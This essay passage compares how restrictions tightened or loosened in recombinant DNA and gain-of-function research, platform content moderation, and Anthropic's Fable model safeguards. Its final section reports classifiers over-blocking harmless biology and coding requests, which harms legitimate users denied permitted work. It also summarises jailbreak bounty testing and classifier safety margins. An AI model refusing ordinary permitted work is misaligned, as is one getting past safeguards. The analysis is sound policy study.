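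Even so, NIH did not abolish the rules. In 1981 David Baltimore and Allan Campbell, two leading scientists in the debate, proposed making them a voluntary code without penalties. The next February, NIH's advisory committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that kept them mandatory. According to the National Academies, the Guidelines later expanded to cover large-scale production, gene therapy and the release of modified organisms into the environment. Most experiments became much less restricted, but the institutions created in response to the early alarm remained after it faded.

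### Gain-of-function research

In 2011, scientists announced that they had made a version of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could pass between mammals. Flu researchers paused this work in January 2012 and resumed it a year later. Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the government issued new policies for such research the following month.

In October 2014, after accidents with dangerous pathogens at federal laboratories, the White House paused new funding for gain-of-function research on influenza and on the viruses that cause SARS and MERS. It commissioned a risk assessment, which had to model accidents because nobody could release a virus to measure its spread. NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services set up a process for reviewing risky proposals one at a time before funding them, although nobody had shown that the research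 was safe.

Covid-19 made the existing rules look too narrow. They focused on pathogens that kill a large share of the people they infect, but Covid-19 had a low fatality rate and still devastated the world. For that reason, a federal advisory board proposed in 2022 that a wider range of pathogens be reviewed (Zimmer and Mueller, 2022). In May 2024 the White House issued a policy that replaced a short list of pathogens with broad categories. The policy was narrower than an earlier proposal, according to *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), a *Science* report reproduced by the University of Nebraska Medical Center. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had wanted tighter rules since the bird flu experiments, gave the policy an A minus and found it clearer than the old guidance (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024).

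That policy was due to take effect a year later. In May 2025, President Trump instead ordered agencies to suspend funding for research that might be dangerous gain-of-function work and to write a stricter policy. In June, NIH told its grant holders how it would terminate or suspend projects, according to the University of Maine's *New NIH “Dangerous Gain-of-Function” Research Requirements for Notification, Suspension, or Termination* (2025).

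The stricter policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026), prohibits federal funding for work likely to have any of seven results, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or recreating an extinct one, if the result could seriously harm society. Agencies can fund a project that might have such a result only after a new review body has checked that the project doesn't meet the definition of dangerous research. An institution that violates the policy can lose its federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

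Under the 1976 Guidelines, a scientist who wanted to do a riskier experiment could often do it in a more secure laboratory. The 2026 policy does not allow this for research that meets its definition of dangerous gain-of-function research. It still requires safeguards for projects that come close to the definition, but it specifies that a plan for reducing risk is not a plan for carrying out dangerous gain-of-function research. ASM, a society of microbiologists, would have preferred the older approach. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, its chief strategy officer said the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead of prohibiting research that could help prevent disease.

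The ban may be less absolute than it sounds, because a footnote tells reviewers to weigh possible medical benefits against the harm. Lipsitch, who supports tighter regulation, thinks agencies could apply the policy in ways that range from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Others expect it to hinder fairly safe work. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the dispute, reports that 40 projects have been suspended since 2025 and that about half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

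One passage of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance, and another gives them 180. The shorter deadline passed on 17 November 2026. Later that month, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of policy changes, still described the suspended NIH projects as paused until the agency set its own requirements.

The ban doesn't cover research with only private funding, and extending it would require further action by regulators or Congress. It also exempts purely computational work, even the design of new biological agents, unless the project involves a country or organization the government distrusts. For now, the White House will monitor the use of AI in biology instead, according to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

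This history looks like a ratchet, with each round starting from stricter rules than the last. The 2012 pause ended, but new policies followed within weeks, and the review process stayed after the 2014 pause ended. The next alarm led to wider review and then a ban. But the danger never passed, so this history doesn't clearly show that restrictions outlast the danger that prompted them. Carrie Wolinetz, a former NIH official, told the Senate that US oversight had been changing as new threats emerged (Wolinetz (2024)), so the rules may have tightened because the danger grew.

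### Why the two histories diverged

A general change in political mood doesn't explain the difference, because NIH proposed loosening some rules for low-risk work while it was helping to carry out the ban on dangerous research. In August 2026, a month after the ban, it proposed a policy to replace the recombinant DNA Guidelines. The new policy would let one committee member or a small group approve certain classes of experiment, which the current rules don't allow, and would no longer cover modified plants (NIH, 2026). It would also extend oversight to natural pathogens and other hazards, so the proposal is not simply deregulation (NIH, *Request for Comment*, 2026).

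#### Whether experiments could show safety

The main fear about recombinant DNA was that a harmless laboratory bacterium might become an epidemic pathogen. Scientists could check this by studying the bacterium, and if the fear was wrong, the test would hurt nobody. Most experiments used the same organism, so the answer covered thousands of them, and NIH could exempt them as a group without judging each inserted gene.

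Gain-of-function researchers often start with a virus that is already dangerous, and the most important question is whether their altered version would spread among people. They cannot test this directly without risking an outbreak. Animal studies help, but animals and people can respond differently.

A long record without accidents does not settle the question either. If a laboratory has a probability *p* of letting a pathogen escape each year, the chance of *n* laboratory-years without an escape is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so a clean record is good evidence only that the true rate is below roughly 3/*n*.

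Suppose, with invented numbers, that laboratories have operated for a combined 1,000 years without an escape. The true escape rate could still be as high as about 0.3% per laboratory per year. If one escape in ten caused a pandemic that killed ten million people, the expected toll could be as high as 3,000 deaths per laboratory per year. Lowering that upper limit to one death would take three million laboratory-years without an escape. Better containment can reduce the real risk much sooner, but the reduction would be very hard to prove from the accident record.

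The best explanation for why the recombinant DNA rules stayed relaxed seems to be that the risks could be tested. This doesn't explain every decision to loosen restrictions, since the 2017 decision came without proof of safety. But a later administration reversed that decision, while the K-12 exemption has survived for more than forty years.

#### The worst case

Both groups of scientists feared an epidemic, so the size of the imagined disaster alone can't explain the difference. Estimates of the risk then moved in opposite directions. Research on K-12 made the original worst case look very unlikely, whereas Covid-19 showed that a virus didn't need to be especially lethal to cause a disaster. People therefore worried about more pathogens, even if they thought the Covid-19 virus had come from an animal.

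A larger worst case also requires more evidence. In the invented example, if the pandemic killed 1,000 people instead of ten million, 300 clean laboratory-years would bring the upper limit down to one death a year. To loosen a restriction on something that could kill millions, officials need either an enormous safety record or a convincing reason the disaster cannot happen.

#### Commercial demand

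Recombinant DNA soon had obvious commercial uses. Talbot lists insulin, growth hormone and interferon among the proteins that bacteria could make, and in June 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that inventors could patent genetically engineered life. Drug company representatives met NIH officials during the 1978 revision to discuss their problems with it.

Demand probably made the rules loosen faster, but it did not start the process. NIH's committee began revising its rules in January 1977, more than five years before American regulators approved the first drug made with recombinant DNA. University scientists were already impatient, and thousands of laboratories eventually used the technique. Gain-of-function research has few paying customers, and far fewer researchers depend on it. Its main promised benefits, better vaccines and earlier warning of new diseases, are valuable but spread across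 the whole population, so nobody has as strong a reason to campaign for it.

#### Who decided

Scientists ran the first pause, and a committee that began with only scientists wrote and revised the Guidelines. Congress considered 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, but none reached a vote of the full House or Senate. This left NIH free to change the rules about every three months once it had a procedure for doing so. A skeptic could say that biologists simply relaxed the restrictions on their own work.

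Cambridge, Massachusetts, is good evidence against that view, because people there with no stake in the experiments reached nearly the same conclusion as NIH. In 1976 the city council halted the riskier recombinant DNA research at Harvard and MIT and appointed a board to study the question. The board included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating oil business, and none of its members knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended allowing the research under the NIH Guidelines with a few extra restrictions.

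The scientists' own pauses ended sooner, after about seven months in 1974–75 and a year in 2012–13, compared with more than three years for the funding pause that began in 2014. This may be because scientists choose narrow pauses they can accept, while politicians step in when the dispute is already serious. White House control over funding let officials restore it in 2017 without a new law, and let a later president suspend it just as easily.

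#### The dispute over the origin of Covid-19

Some people think Covid-19 began with an accident at a laboratory in Wuhan, China, and others think it passed from animals to people. According to the *Science* report, concern about US-funded studies in Wuhan was one of the reasons for the 2024 policy. The 2026 ban on funding research in countries of concern is consistent with the same worry.

Yet gain-of-function research was already controversial before the dispute over the pandemic's origin, with pauses in 2012 and 2014. The 2022 proposal could also cite the pandemic's death toll without taking a side on its origin. Without the dispute, the government would probably still have widened its reviews, much as it did in 2024, but an outright ban seems considerably less likely. The dispute gave supporters of a ban a possible example of the disaster they feared, and their opponents could not rule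 it out. Restrictions may therefore tighten if enough people believe an accident happened, even if it didn't, as long as the evidence stays unclear.

### Which claims about AI could be tested safely

AI companies could justify loosening their blocks on biology questions with several different claims, but only some of those claims have a harmless test.

| Claim | Harmless test | What would remain uncertain |
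|---|---|---|
| A classifier no longer blocks ordinary biology | Send it questions that experts consider harmless | Whether the sample resembles what users ask |
| A model adds little to what people can already do | Compare volunteers with and without it on harmless substitute tasks | Whether the result holds for dangerous pathogens |
| Safeguards withstand attackers | Pay experts to try to get past them | Attacks that nobody has thought of |
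| Almost nobody would attempt a biological attack | None that measures intent directly | Nearly everything |

The best equivalent of the K-12 exemption would be a class of questions whose answers cannot bring anyone much closer to causing an epidemic, whatever the user intends. Questions about inherited heart disease are a plausible example. A company could ask infection experts to define such a class, then check that a classifier recognizes it. The company would not need to estimate how many terrorists use its model, and it could lift restrictions on most biology questions while still tightly restricting help with making pathogens more transmissible.

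Comparing volunteers who use a model with volunteers who don't is more useful when the model fails to help than when it succeeds. If novices do no better with the model on an easier, harmless task, it probably wouldn't help them much with a harder, dangerous one. If they do much better, they might still fail at the dangerous task for other reasons, but a company could not check that safely. The results also go out of date. A 1977 test of the bacterium K-12 still applied in 1981, but a test of an AI model is much weaker evidence about the model that replaces it. Companies would need to repeat the tests with each major release and give testers enough access that the safeguards don't prevent the measurement.

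Tests of safeguards have the same statistical limit as records of laboratory accidents. A thousand failed attempts to get past a classifier would suggest a success rate below 0.3% for that kind of attempt, but attackers can try many times, share what works and invent new methods. For the most dangerous questions, that upper limit would still be too high for a company to rely on the test record alone.

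Trusted access for these questions would resemble the 2017 review process. Vetting users can make misuse less likely and let useful research continue, but it does not show that the capability is safe to release. If an approved user were later linked to an outbreak, even by disputed evidence, a company or government could quickly withdraw access. Permission for a class of harmless questions would probably last longer, because it would not depend on trusting the people who ask them.

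## Social media: whether platform rules trend or swing

Social media companies write most of their own rules and can change them within days, without asking a government or a scientific committee. They enforce these rules on billions of posts, largely with automated systems. Content moderation, which means deciding which posts to remove or hide, is therefore a close precedent for the restrictions that AI companies set themselves. Facebook, Twitter and YouTube added rules until about 2021, then dropped many of those on politics and health. Their child safety rules mostly kept getting stricter.

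### Growth and retreat

Twitter's first rules, published in January 2009, ran to 567 words. By November 2022 they had grown to 19,131 words across many linked pages, according to *Turning back time for Content Moderation* (2022), in which HIIG, a Berlin internet institute, tracked every change to the text. The growth came in waves and sped up from the second half of 2017. Word counts are a crude measure of how strict the rules are, because exceptions add words just as bans do, and some of the pages existed before Twitter made them part of its rules.

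The rules also came to cover new subjects. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) dates Twitter's explicit policy on hateful conduct to 2015, its rules on Covid-19 misinformation to 2020 and its policy on misinformation during crises to 2022. Facebook, too, often changed its rules after a crisis. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, it banned praise and support for the attackers, as *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (2023) recounts. A month earlier, YouTube had begun removing claims that fraud changed the result of the 2020 presidential election.

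Some research on archived rules ends too early to show whether platforms later loosened them. *How harassment and hate speech policies have changed over time* (Dubois and Reepschlager, 2024) compares the policies and blog posts of Facebook, Twitter and Reddit from 2005 to 2020.

Elon Musk bought Twitter, which he later renamed X, on 27 October 2022 and dismissed about two-thirds of its employees. A month later, HIIG found that none of the content rules had changed. But Twitter had already stopped enforcing its Covid-19 rules, so a study of the written rules alone would have missed the start of the loosening. In June 2023 YouTube stopped removing false claims about the 2020 election.

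Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, followed in January 2025. It ended its payments to outside fact-checkers in the United States and replaced them with Community Notes, which users write and rate. It also limited most automated searching to illegal content and severe violations, and changed its hate speech rules to allow some attacks on immigrants and LGBTQ people. Meta loosened its rules further in March 2026, when it announced that it would remove content about QAnon, a conspiracy theory, and Antifa, a far-left movement, only if a post also contained signs of a threat (Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026)).

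Volunteers write separate rules for each Reddit community, which makes it possible to count reversals. *The Bureaucratization of the Internet* (2026) followed those rules from 2011 to 2023 and found 30 shifts from broad to strict regulation and 25 shifts back. If rules only tended to tighten, there would have been far fewer shifts back. However, the strict communities differed mainly in their rules on spam, formatting and enforcement, while rules against harassment were common under both kinds of regulation.

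### Meta's figures before and after January 2025

Meta publishes the number of posts it removes and estimates how many of those removals were mistakes. It also estimates prevalence, the share of views that go to content breaking its rules. The table combines Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Second Quarter 2021* (2021) and its later reports with removal counts from Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*.

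| Measure | Before January 2025 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech removals on Facebook, per quarter | 31.5 million (Q2 2021) | 3.4 million (Q1 2025) |
| Spam removals on Facebook, per quarter | 730 million (Q4 2024) | 366 million (Q1 2025) |
| Share of removals that were mistakes | 10–20% (December 2024, excluding large spam attacks) | Under 10% on Facebook and 13% on Instagram (Q3 2025); about 9% and 8% (mid-2026) |
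| Prevalence of bullying on Facebook | 0.06–0.07% (Q4 2024) | 0.07–0.08% (Q1 2025) |
| Prevalence of violent content on Facebook | 0.06–0.07% (Q4 2024) | 0.09% (Q1 2025); 0.20–0.21% (Q2 2026) |

Removals fell partly because Meta stopped looking for many violations. The two hate speech figures are almost four years apart, so the January 2025 changes may not explain the whole drop. Meta also prohibited less hate speech by the end of that period, which would have lowered the number of removals even if people had posted the same things.

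Meta's figures on moderation mistakes make its improvement look larger than it is. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) said that mistakes in the United States had halved, and *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75%. Yet in the third quarter, about one removal in ten worldwide was still wrong, according to *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). A company that removes fewer posts will make fewer mistakes even if its judgment hasn't improved. For example, if it cuts removals from 1,000 to 400 a day and still gets 15% wrong, its mistakes fall by 60%, from 150 to 60 a day.

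SMEX, a digital rights group, made much the same criticism. The R Street Institute's *Meta’s bet on decentralized moderation could be working* assessed the halving more favorably. Some of the improvement is probably real, since Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) shows that Instagram's error rate fell from as much as 13% to about 8% in under a year. But an error rate for removals doesn't count the harmful posts a company leaves up.

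Prevalence is meant to measure those, and for violent content on Facebook it roughly tripled. Meta gave a different reason almost every time the number changed. It attributed the rise in the second quarter of 2025 to its efforts to reduce mistakes, a later rise mostly to changes in how reviewers labeled samples, and the rise in 2026 to real-world events. Labeling can change the figure, since better reviewer training had already raised it in 2024, before the policy changed (Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024)). So looser enforcement caused some of the increase, but nobody outside the company can tell how much.

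Prevalence is even less reliable for judging a change in the rules, because it counts only what the current rules forbid. If Meta permits an insult that it used to remove, posts containing that insult disappear from the figure. The reported prevalence of hate speech could therefore stay stable after January 2025 even if there were much more of what the old rules called hate speech.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, avoided this problem by applying Meta's current rules to both periods. According to *Meta Changed Its Speech Rules. Then Threats Against Politicians Skyrocketed*, it collected nearly 8 million comments on the Facebook posts of 100 members of Congress, from the six months before the changes and the six months after. Comments that an AI system flagged as likely violent threats rose from 1,800 to 7,600, and those flagged as likely hate speech rose from 6,900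 to 30,000. Because even the new rules forbade these comments, the increase points more to weaker enforcement than to looser rules. But the second period included the start of Donald Trump's new presidency, when people may have been angrier with Congress, and the counts don't adjust for any growth in the number of comments.

### Politics, owners and advertisers

Twitter is the clearest case of a new owner reversing policy. But new ownership can't fully explain why platforms loosened their rules, because YouTube and Meta did so under the same owners who had tightened them.

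Politics seems to have mattered more at Meta, which announced its changes two weeks before Trump's inauguration. Social Media Today sarcastically called the match with Trump's preferences "completely coincidental". Politics explains YouTube's 2023 change less well, since Joe Biden was president. By then the 2020 election was more than two years old and the removals prevented less harm, so the relaxation view explains that decision at least as well.

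Advertisers have mostly pushed for stricter rules. In 2021 Starbucks threatened to leave Facebook over hateful replies to its posts on social causes (Glenday, 2021, *Hate speech comprises 6 of every 10,000 Facebook views despite improvement*). But many advertisers stopped buying space on Twitter after Musk took over, and he loosened the rules anyway. Advertisers can evidently make loosening expensive without being able to prevent it. With only three large companies to compare, it is hard to say more precisely how much each of these pressures matters.

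### Child safety

When Meta cut back its automated searches for milder violations in January 2025, it made an exception for teenagers and continued to hide bullying and other harmful posts from them. It loosened one set of restrictions while keeping another, under the same owner and president.

Meta's work against sexual exploitation grew over the following year. Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent 1.7 million reports of child sexual exploitation to the US clearinghouse for such cases in the first quarter of 2025 and 2.6 million in the fourth. Between November 2025 and January 2026, Meta removed 344,000 advertisements for apps that make fake nude images. In December 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it had removed 1.8 million accounts in three months on suspicion of sextortion (blackmailing people with sexual images). These counts would also rise if there were more abuse to find, but they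 do rule out a general retreat from moderation.

One likely reason for the difference is that people agree that child abuse is wrong, so politicians can't win votes by promising to tolerate sextortion the way they can by promising to end censorship of opinions about immigration.

But child safety rules don't tighten everywhere. People who wanted stricter rules lost in 2026, when the EU exempted encrypted chats from message scanning because many voters and companies value private messages. Child safety restrictions seem to meet serious resistance when they place a heavy burden on adults.

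### Australia's age limit

Since December 2025, Australia has required large platforms to keep children under 16 from having accounts. Companies that break the rule face fines of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars (about US$35 million), but children and their parents do not face fines.

The first results of Australia's ban on social media for under-16s were weak. The share of under-16s with an account fell from 52.4% in December to 42.1% in March, and the share using social media with or without an account fell from 85.9% to 81.5% (Xinhua, *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented*, 2026). These figures come from the regulator's two-year study, which surveyed more than 4,000 participants (The News International, *Most Australian teens still active on social media despite ban*, 2026). A separate university study found that more than 85% of under-16s still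 used restricted platforms (Australian Herald, *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact*). Most children who already had accounts either kept them or opened new ones. Under-16s don't seem to have moved to AI chatbots instead, since *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (Holt, 2026) reports no significant change in chatbot use.

Comparing two dates can't separate the law's effect from other changes between them, and three months is a short time for companies to build age checks. Still, the government's response is informative. It blamed the platforms, defended the law by comparing it to minimum drinking ages (iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026)), and announced plans to double the maximum fine. The regulator was also investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube.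 Denmark and Malaysia had announced their own age limits before any results were available.

Poor performance led to a harsher penalty, but errors in moderating political speech helped end the rules. The Australian law is only a year old, and it may still face a backlash if effective age checks require every adult to show identification.

### From scandal to retreat

The rules on Covid-19 show how a swing happens. False cures and vaccine rumors spread on the platforms while people were dying, and politicians and journalists blamed the companies. The companies responded with new rules because they could write them quickly and point to them in public.

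The companies then had to apply those rules to an enormous number of posts, on a subject that scientists were still trying to understand. In February 2021 Facebook began to remove claims that the virus was man-made. It stopped in May, after the possibility of a laboratory accident had entered mainstream debate. Mistakes like this were easy to see because anyone whose post was removed could complain, often to a large audience elsewhere.

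Each mistake gave opponents evidence for a broader charge of censorship. Complaints changed fairly little until opponents gained power over the companies, as Musk did by buying Twitter and Trump did by winning an election. By then the pandemic had also receded, so the companies risked less by giving in. Twitter dropped its Covid-19 rules in 2022, and YouTube retired the last of its separate Covid-19 rules in December 2024.

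Enforcement mistakes don't always lead a platform to loosen its rules. Automated systems make mistakes on every subject, and in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, Constantin (July 2026) reported that people who lost their accounts by mistake could often appeal only to another AI system. But where nobody powerful wants a rule gone, a company can apologize, restore the accounts and keep the rule.

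It is less clear that loosening leads to another round of tightening. The rise in threats against members of Congress could have been the scandal that started one, but by late 2026 Meta had not restored its earlier rules. So far, platform rules have tightened over one long period and then loosened once, which is enough to reject the idea that rules on contested speech only tighten, but too little to establish a regular cycle.

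### What the swing left in staff, tools and law

Staff were the easiest thing for platforms to cut, as Twitter's dismissals showed. Measured by removals, Facebook also kept little of its earlier enforcement. It removed 3.4 million pieces of hate speech in the first quarter of 2025, the fewest in any quarter since 2018.

The tools have lasted longer. Meta turned off some of its automated systems while it worked on them and raised the level of confidence others needed before removing a post. Both steps are easy to reverse. The Oversight Board, a body Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, has also outlasted the period of tightening. In 2026 it overruled Meta and ordered the removal of a faked video of a British politician because it contained hate speech against refugees (Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026)). Some tools later helped platforms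 loosen moderation. Twitter launched the forerunner of Community Notes in early 2021, when it was still adding rules, and Meta later used the same idea to replace its fact-checkers.

The most durable platform rules have been laws, mainly in Europe. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish regular reports and give users a way to flag illegal content. Meta changed its worldwide reporting schedule in 2026 to match the EU's, and that November it made flagging easier for European users, according to *Meta streamlines reporting options for EU users* (Hutchinson, 2026). Neither Musk nor Trump could repeal a European law, though companies can comply reluctantly.

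The AI restrictions most likely to swing in the same way are those on what a model may say about elections, immigration or vaccines. People disagree about the right answers, and a user can publish a foolish refusal within minutes. Restrictions on help with making a pathogen are more like rules against child abuse material, because almost nobody will campaign to lift them. Biologists will complain when a classifier blocks harmless questions, but a company can satisfy them by making the classifier more accurate while keeping the prohibition. Australia's experience suggests that if such a safeguard failed to stop an attacker, governments would demand a stricter one.

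## AI models: whether better safeguards mean fewer blocked requests

Meta made fewer moderation mistakes after 2025 partly because it removed fewer posts. Between June and November 2026, Anthropic repeatedly cut the number of requests that its Fable models block, by 40% to 85% each time, even as the models became more capable. A more accurate classifier could explain these cuts, but as in Meta's case, there may be other causes, such as a change in what the company forbids or a decision to accept more risk.

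### The safety margin and the fallback

Before Fable 5, Anthropic's classifiers blocked only biology requests related to biological weapons. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic's launch announcement of 9 June, explains why the company no longer thought this was enough. Well-resourced groups might want help with risky research, and the models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, Anthropic's models beat specialized protein models at predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, even though Anthropic hadn't trained them for the task. The virus was a harmless type that carries gene therapies into cells, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous one. Anthropic therefore launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology requests blocked.

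Anthropic ranks requests from clearly harmless to clearly harmful, with dual-use requests in between. The safety margin is the range of harmless requests next to the dual-use ones that the classifier also blocks. Blocking them gives some protection against jailbreaks (ways of tricking a model's safeguards), because someone who gets only slightly past the classifier will usually reach harmless material. Anthropic made Fable 5's safety margin for cybersecurity much larger than in any earlier launch.

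Blocked requests go to a weaker model, which at first was always Opus 4.8. In July, Anthropic began sending blocked biology requests to the new Opus 5 instead. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, Opus 5 scored 10.2 percentage points higher than Opus 4.8 on an organic chemistry benchmark and 7.7 points higher on a set of protein tasks. People with blocked biology questions therefore got better answers from July, before Anthropic had reduced the number of blocks.

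At launch, the company said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions. This average hides large differences between users. If 20 of every 1,000 sessions were about biology and the classifier blocked all 20, biology would add only two percentage points to the average, but a biologist could hardly use the model for her work.

### Block rates from June to November

Anthropic made the first large cut on 7 August, reducing biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests. Users could then ask Fable 5 about lab results, symptoms and textbook biology, and doctors could get more help with clinical work. Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic told users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. Pogorelec reports that in early tests of Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, cybersecurity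 blocks fell by about another 60% and biology blocks by about 40%.

The table chains these reductions together, starting from 100 for Fable 5 before each cut.

| Version | Cybersecurity blocks | Biology blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, before the cuts | 100 | 100 |
| Fable 5, after the August update | 100 | 15 |
| Fable 5.1, September | 40 | 15 |
| Fable 5.2, November | 16 | 9 |

The November figure is 16 for cybersecurity (100 × 0.4 × 0.4) and 9 for biology (100 × 0.15 × 0.6). Taken at face value, these figures mean that Fable 5.2 blocks about a sixth as many cybersecurity requests as Fable 5 did and fewer than a tenth as many biology requests.

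These totals are only illustrative because the steps don't measure the same thing. The September figure for cybersecurity is an average per session in Claude Code, while the November figure covers Claude Code, the Claude.ai chatbot and Cowork, a tool for office work. Programmers and office workers ask different questions, so a classifier might improve a lot for one group and very little for the other. In August Anthropic applied the 85% for biology to all biology-related fallbacks, but in September it applied the figure to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If the September definition is right, the index doesn't cover professional research.

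The starting point for cybersecurity is also too high, because the September reduction is measured against safeguards that Anthropic had tightened in July. When it restored Fable 5 that month, its new classifier flagged more harmless coding requests. If the July change raised blocks by half, for example, launch would be at about 67 on the table's scale, and the fall from launch to November would be 76% instead of 84%. There would still be a fall, since Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 confirms that the new safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch.

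The November figures also allow a rough estimate of what Fable 5.1 was blocking. Total blocks fell by about 55%, with cybersecurity blocks down 60% and biology blocks down 40%. If there were no other kinds of block, cybersecurity made up about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks, because 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%. Rounding could move this share by ten percentage points or so, but the estimate still suggests that programmers and security workers ran into most of the blocks, and that the overall figure is a poor guide to the change for biologists.

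### More accurate classifiers or looser rules

Anthropic described the September change as 60% fewer false positives, but part of it was a change in the rules. Fable 5 had not been allowed to search software for vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could use, while Fable 5.1 was allowed to search for them in source code. Under the old rules, a classifier that blocked such a search was working as Anthropic intended, so the block wasn't a false positive as the company uses the term.

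Comparing Opus 5 with Fable 5 gives some idea of how much the rule mattered. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 describes its cybersecurity safeguards as the same as Fable 5's, except that Opus 5 may look for vulnerabilities in source code, but Anthropic expected them to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. Fable 5's larger safety margin probably explains some of that difference, but the new permission could easily explain most of it. Fable 5.1 got the same permission, and its blocks fell by less, perhaps because Anthropic gave it a wider safety margin to match its stronger hacking abilities. So in September Anthropic made one decision that loosened the restriction and another that tightened it, and the loosening had the larger effect on users.

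The biology update in August is a clearer case of improved accuracy. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the written rules about what it should block, and described harmless uses in much more detail. After experts inside and outside the company commented on the draft, Anthropic made new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. The process took several weeks. The November cuts also seem to come mostly from better accuracy, since Fable 5.2 still blocks the main categories that Fable 5.1 did.

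A lower block rate doesn't show whether a classifier now misses more dangerous requests. Suppose a classifier sees 1,000 requests, ten of them dangerous, and blocks all ten along with 400 harmless ones. The company could reduce the 400 to 60 by making the classifier less sensitive, so that it misses two dangerous requests, or by retraining it so that it still catches all ten. In both cases the company could truthfully announce that it blocks 85% fewer harmless requests.

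Anthropic has some evidence that it did the second. Before Fable 5's launch, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours trying to win rewards for breaking its safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, which would remove the safeguards across a whole class of tasks, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Two outside organizations and the testing company Gray Swan then attacked Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic found no evidence of a critical jailbreak. It considers Fable 5.2's safeguards equally robust.

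These tests are reassuring about determined attackers, but they don't show what share of dangerous requests each version missed. Anthropic also hedges slightly when describing the August update, saying it checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. Without a miss rate for each version, outsiders have to trust that the company hasn't traded some safety for fewer complaints.

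### What stayed blocked

In cybersecurity, Fable 5.1 still sends Opus models any work that involves writing exploits (code that uses a vulnerability to break into a system), penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission), or searching for vulnerabilities in binaries (the compiled form in which companies usually sell software). Fable 5.2 still blocks at least exploit writing and penetration testing.

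The rule on exploits is the easiest to defend. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Mythos wrote an exploit for a publicly known Windows flaw in 31 minutes. A company that takes a week to install an update would be exposed for nearly the whole week.

The distinction between source code and binaries is less reliable. Anthropic thinks attackers are more likely to search binaries, presumably because a company has its own source code and an intruder usually doesn't. But anyone can read the source code of open-source programs, and much of the world's software depends on them. For those programs, the rule helps attackers and defenders find flaws about equally, and defenders benefit only if they fix the flaws first.

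Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research, and legitimate users can lose a lot as a result. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 design proteins that bind to 12 chosen targets, an early step in making many drugs. Nearly half of the designs worked in laboratory tests, compared with a typical 10–15%. Anyone can buy access to Fable 5.1, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1, but its safeguards send molecular design requests to Opus.

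Anthropic also tightened one restriction while loosening the others. Distillation means training a model on a better model's answers, and competitors sometimes do it with thousands of fake accounts. From September, new accounts on Anthropic's API could no longer edit the model's earlier messages in a conversation while keeping the record of its reasoning, a technique distillers had used. Existing accounts could still do this for the time being. The block rates for cybersecurity and biology don't cover this restriction.

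### Independent tests of over-blocking

Outside evidence mainly covers Fable 5's first weeks. *Claude Fable 5*, a guide on findskill.ai, reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on about 8% of its benchmark runs, mostly in science-heavy tests. Anthropic's figure is less than 5% of sessions. The two are compatible because benchmarks contain more hard science than ordinary use.

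The safeguards also made the model harder to test. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, several independent organizations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test questions or passed them to Opus 4.8. Others withheld their private test questions because Anthropic had begun to store all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days. Anthropic introduced this new condition on users to help it detect complex attacks. In September, it relaxed the condition for eligible business customers, who could use Fable without any retention until a new system was ready to store the data on their own cloud servers.

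Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, so comparing their benchmark scores can show the effect of blocking better than counting blocked requests can. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The safeguards therefore prevented the model from completing about one in twelve of the tasks it otherwise could, even with Opus answering the blocked requests. Opus 5, which costs half as much as Fable, scored 52.3%, so the safeguards removed more than half of the advantage Fable would otherwise have had over it on this test. On a science benchmark in November, the gap between Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 was only 0.7 percentage points. The two benchmarks are too different to show a trend, but repeating the same one with each release would be a good way to track over-blocking.

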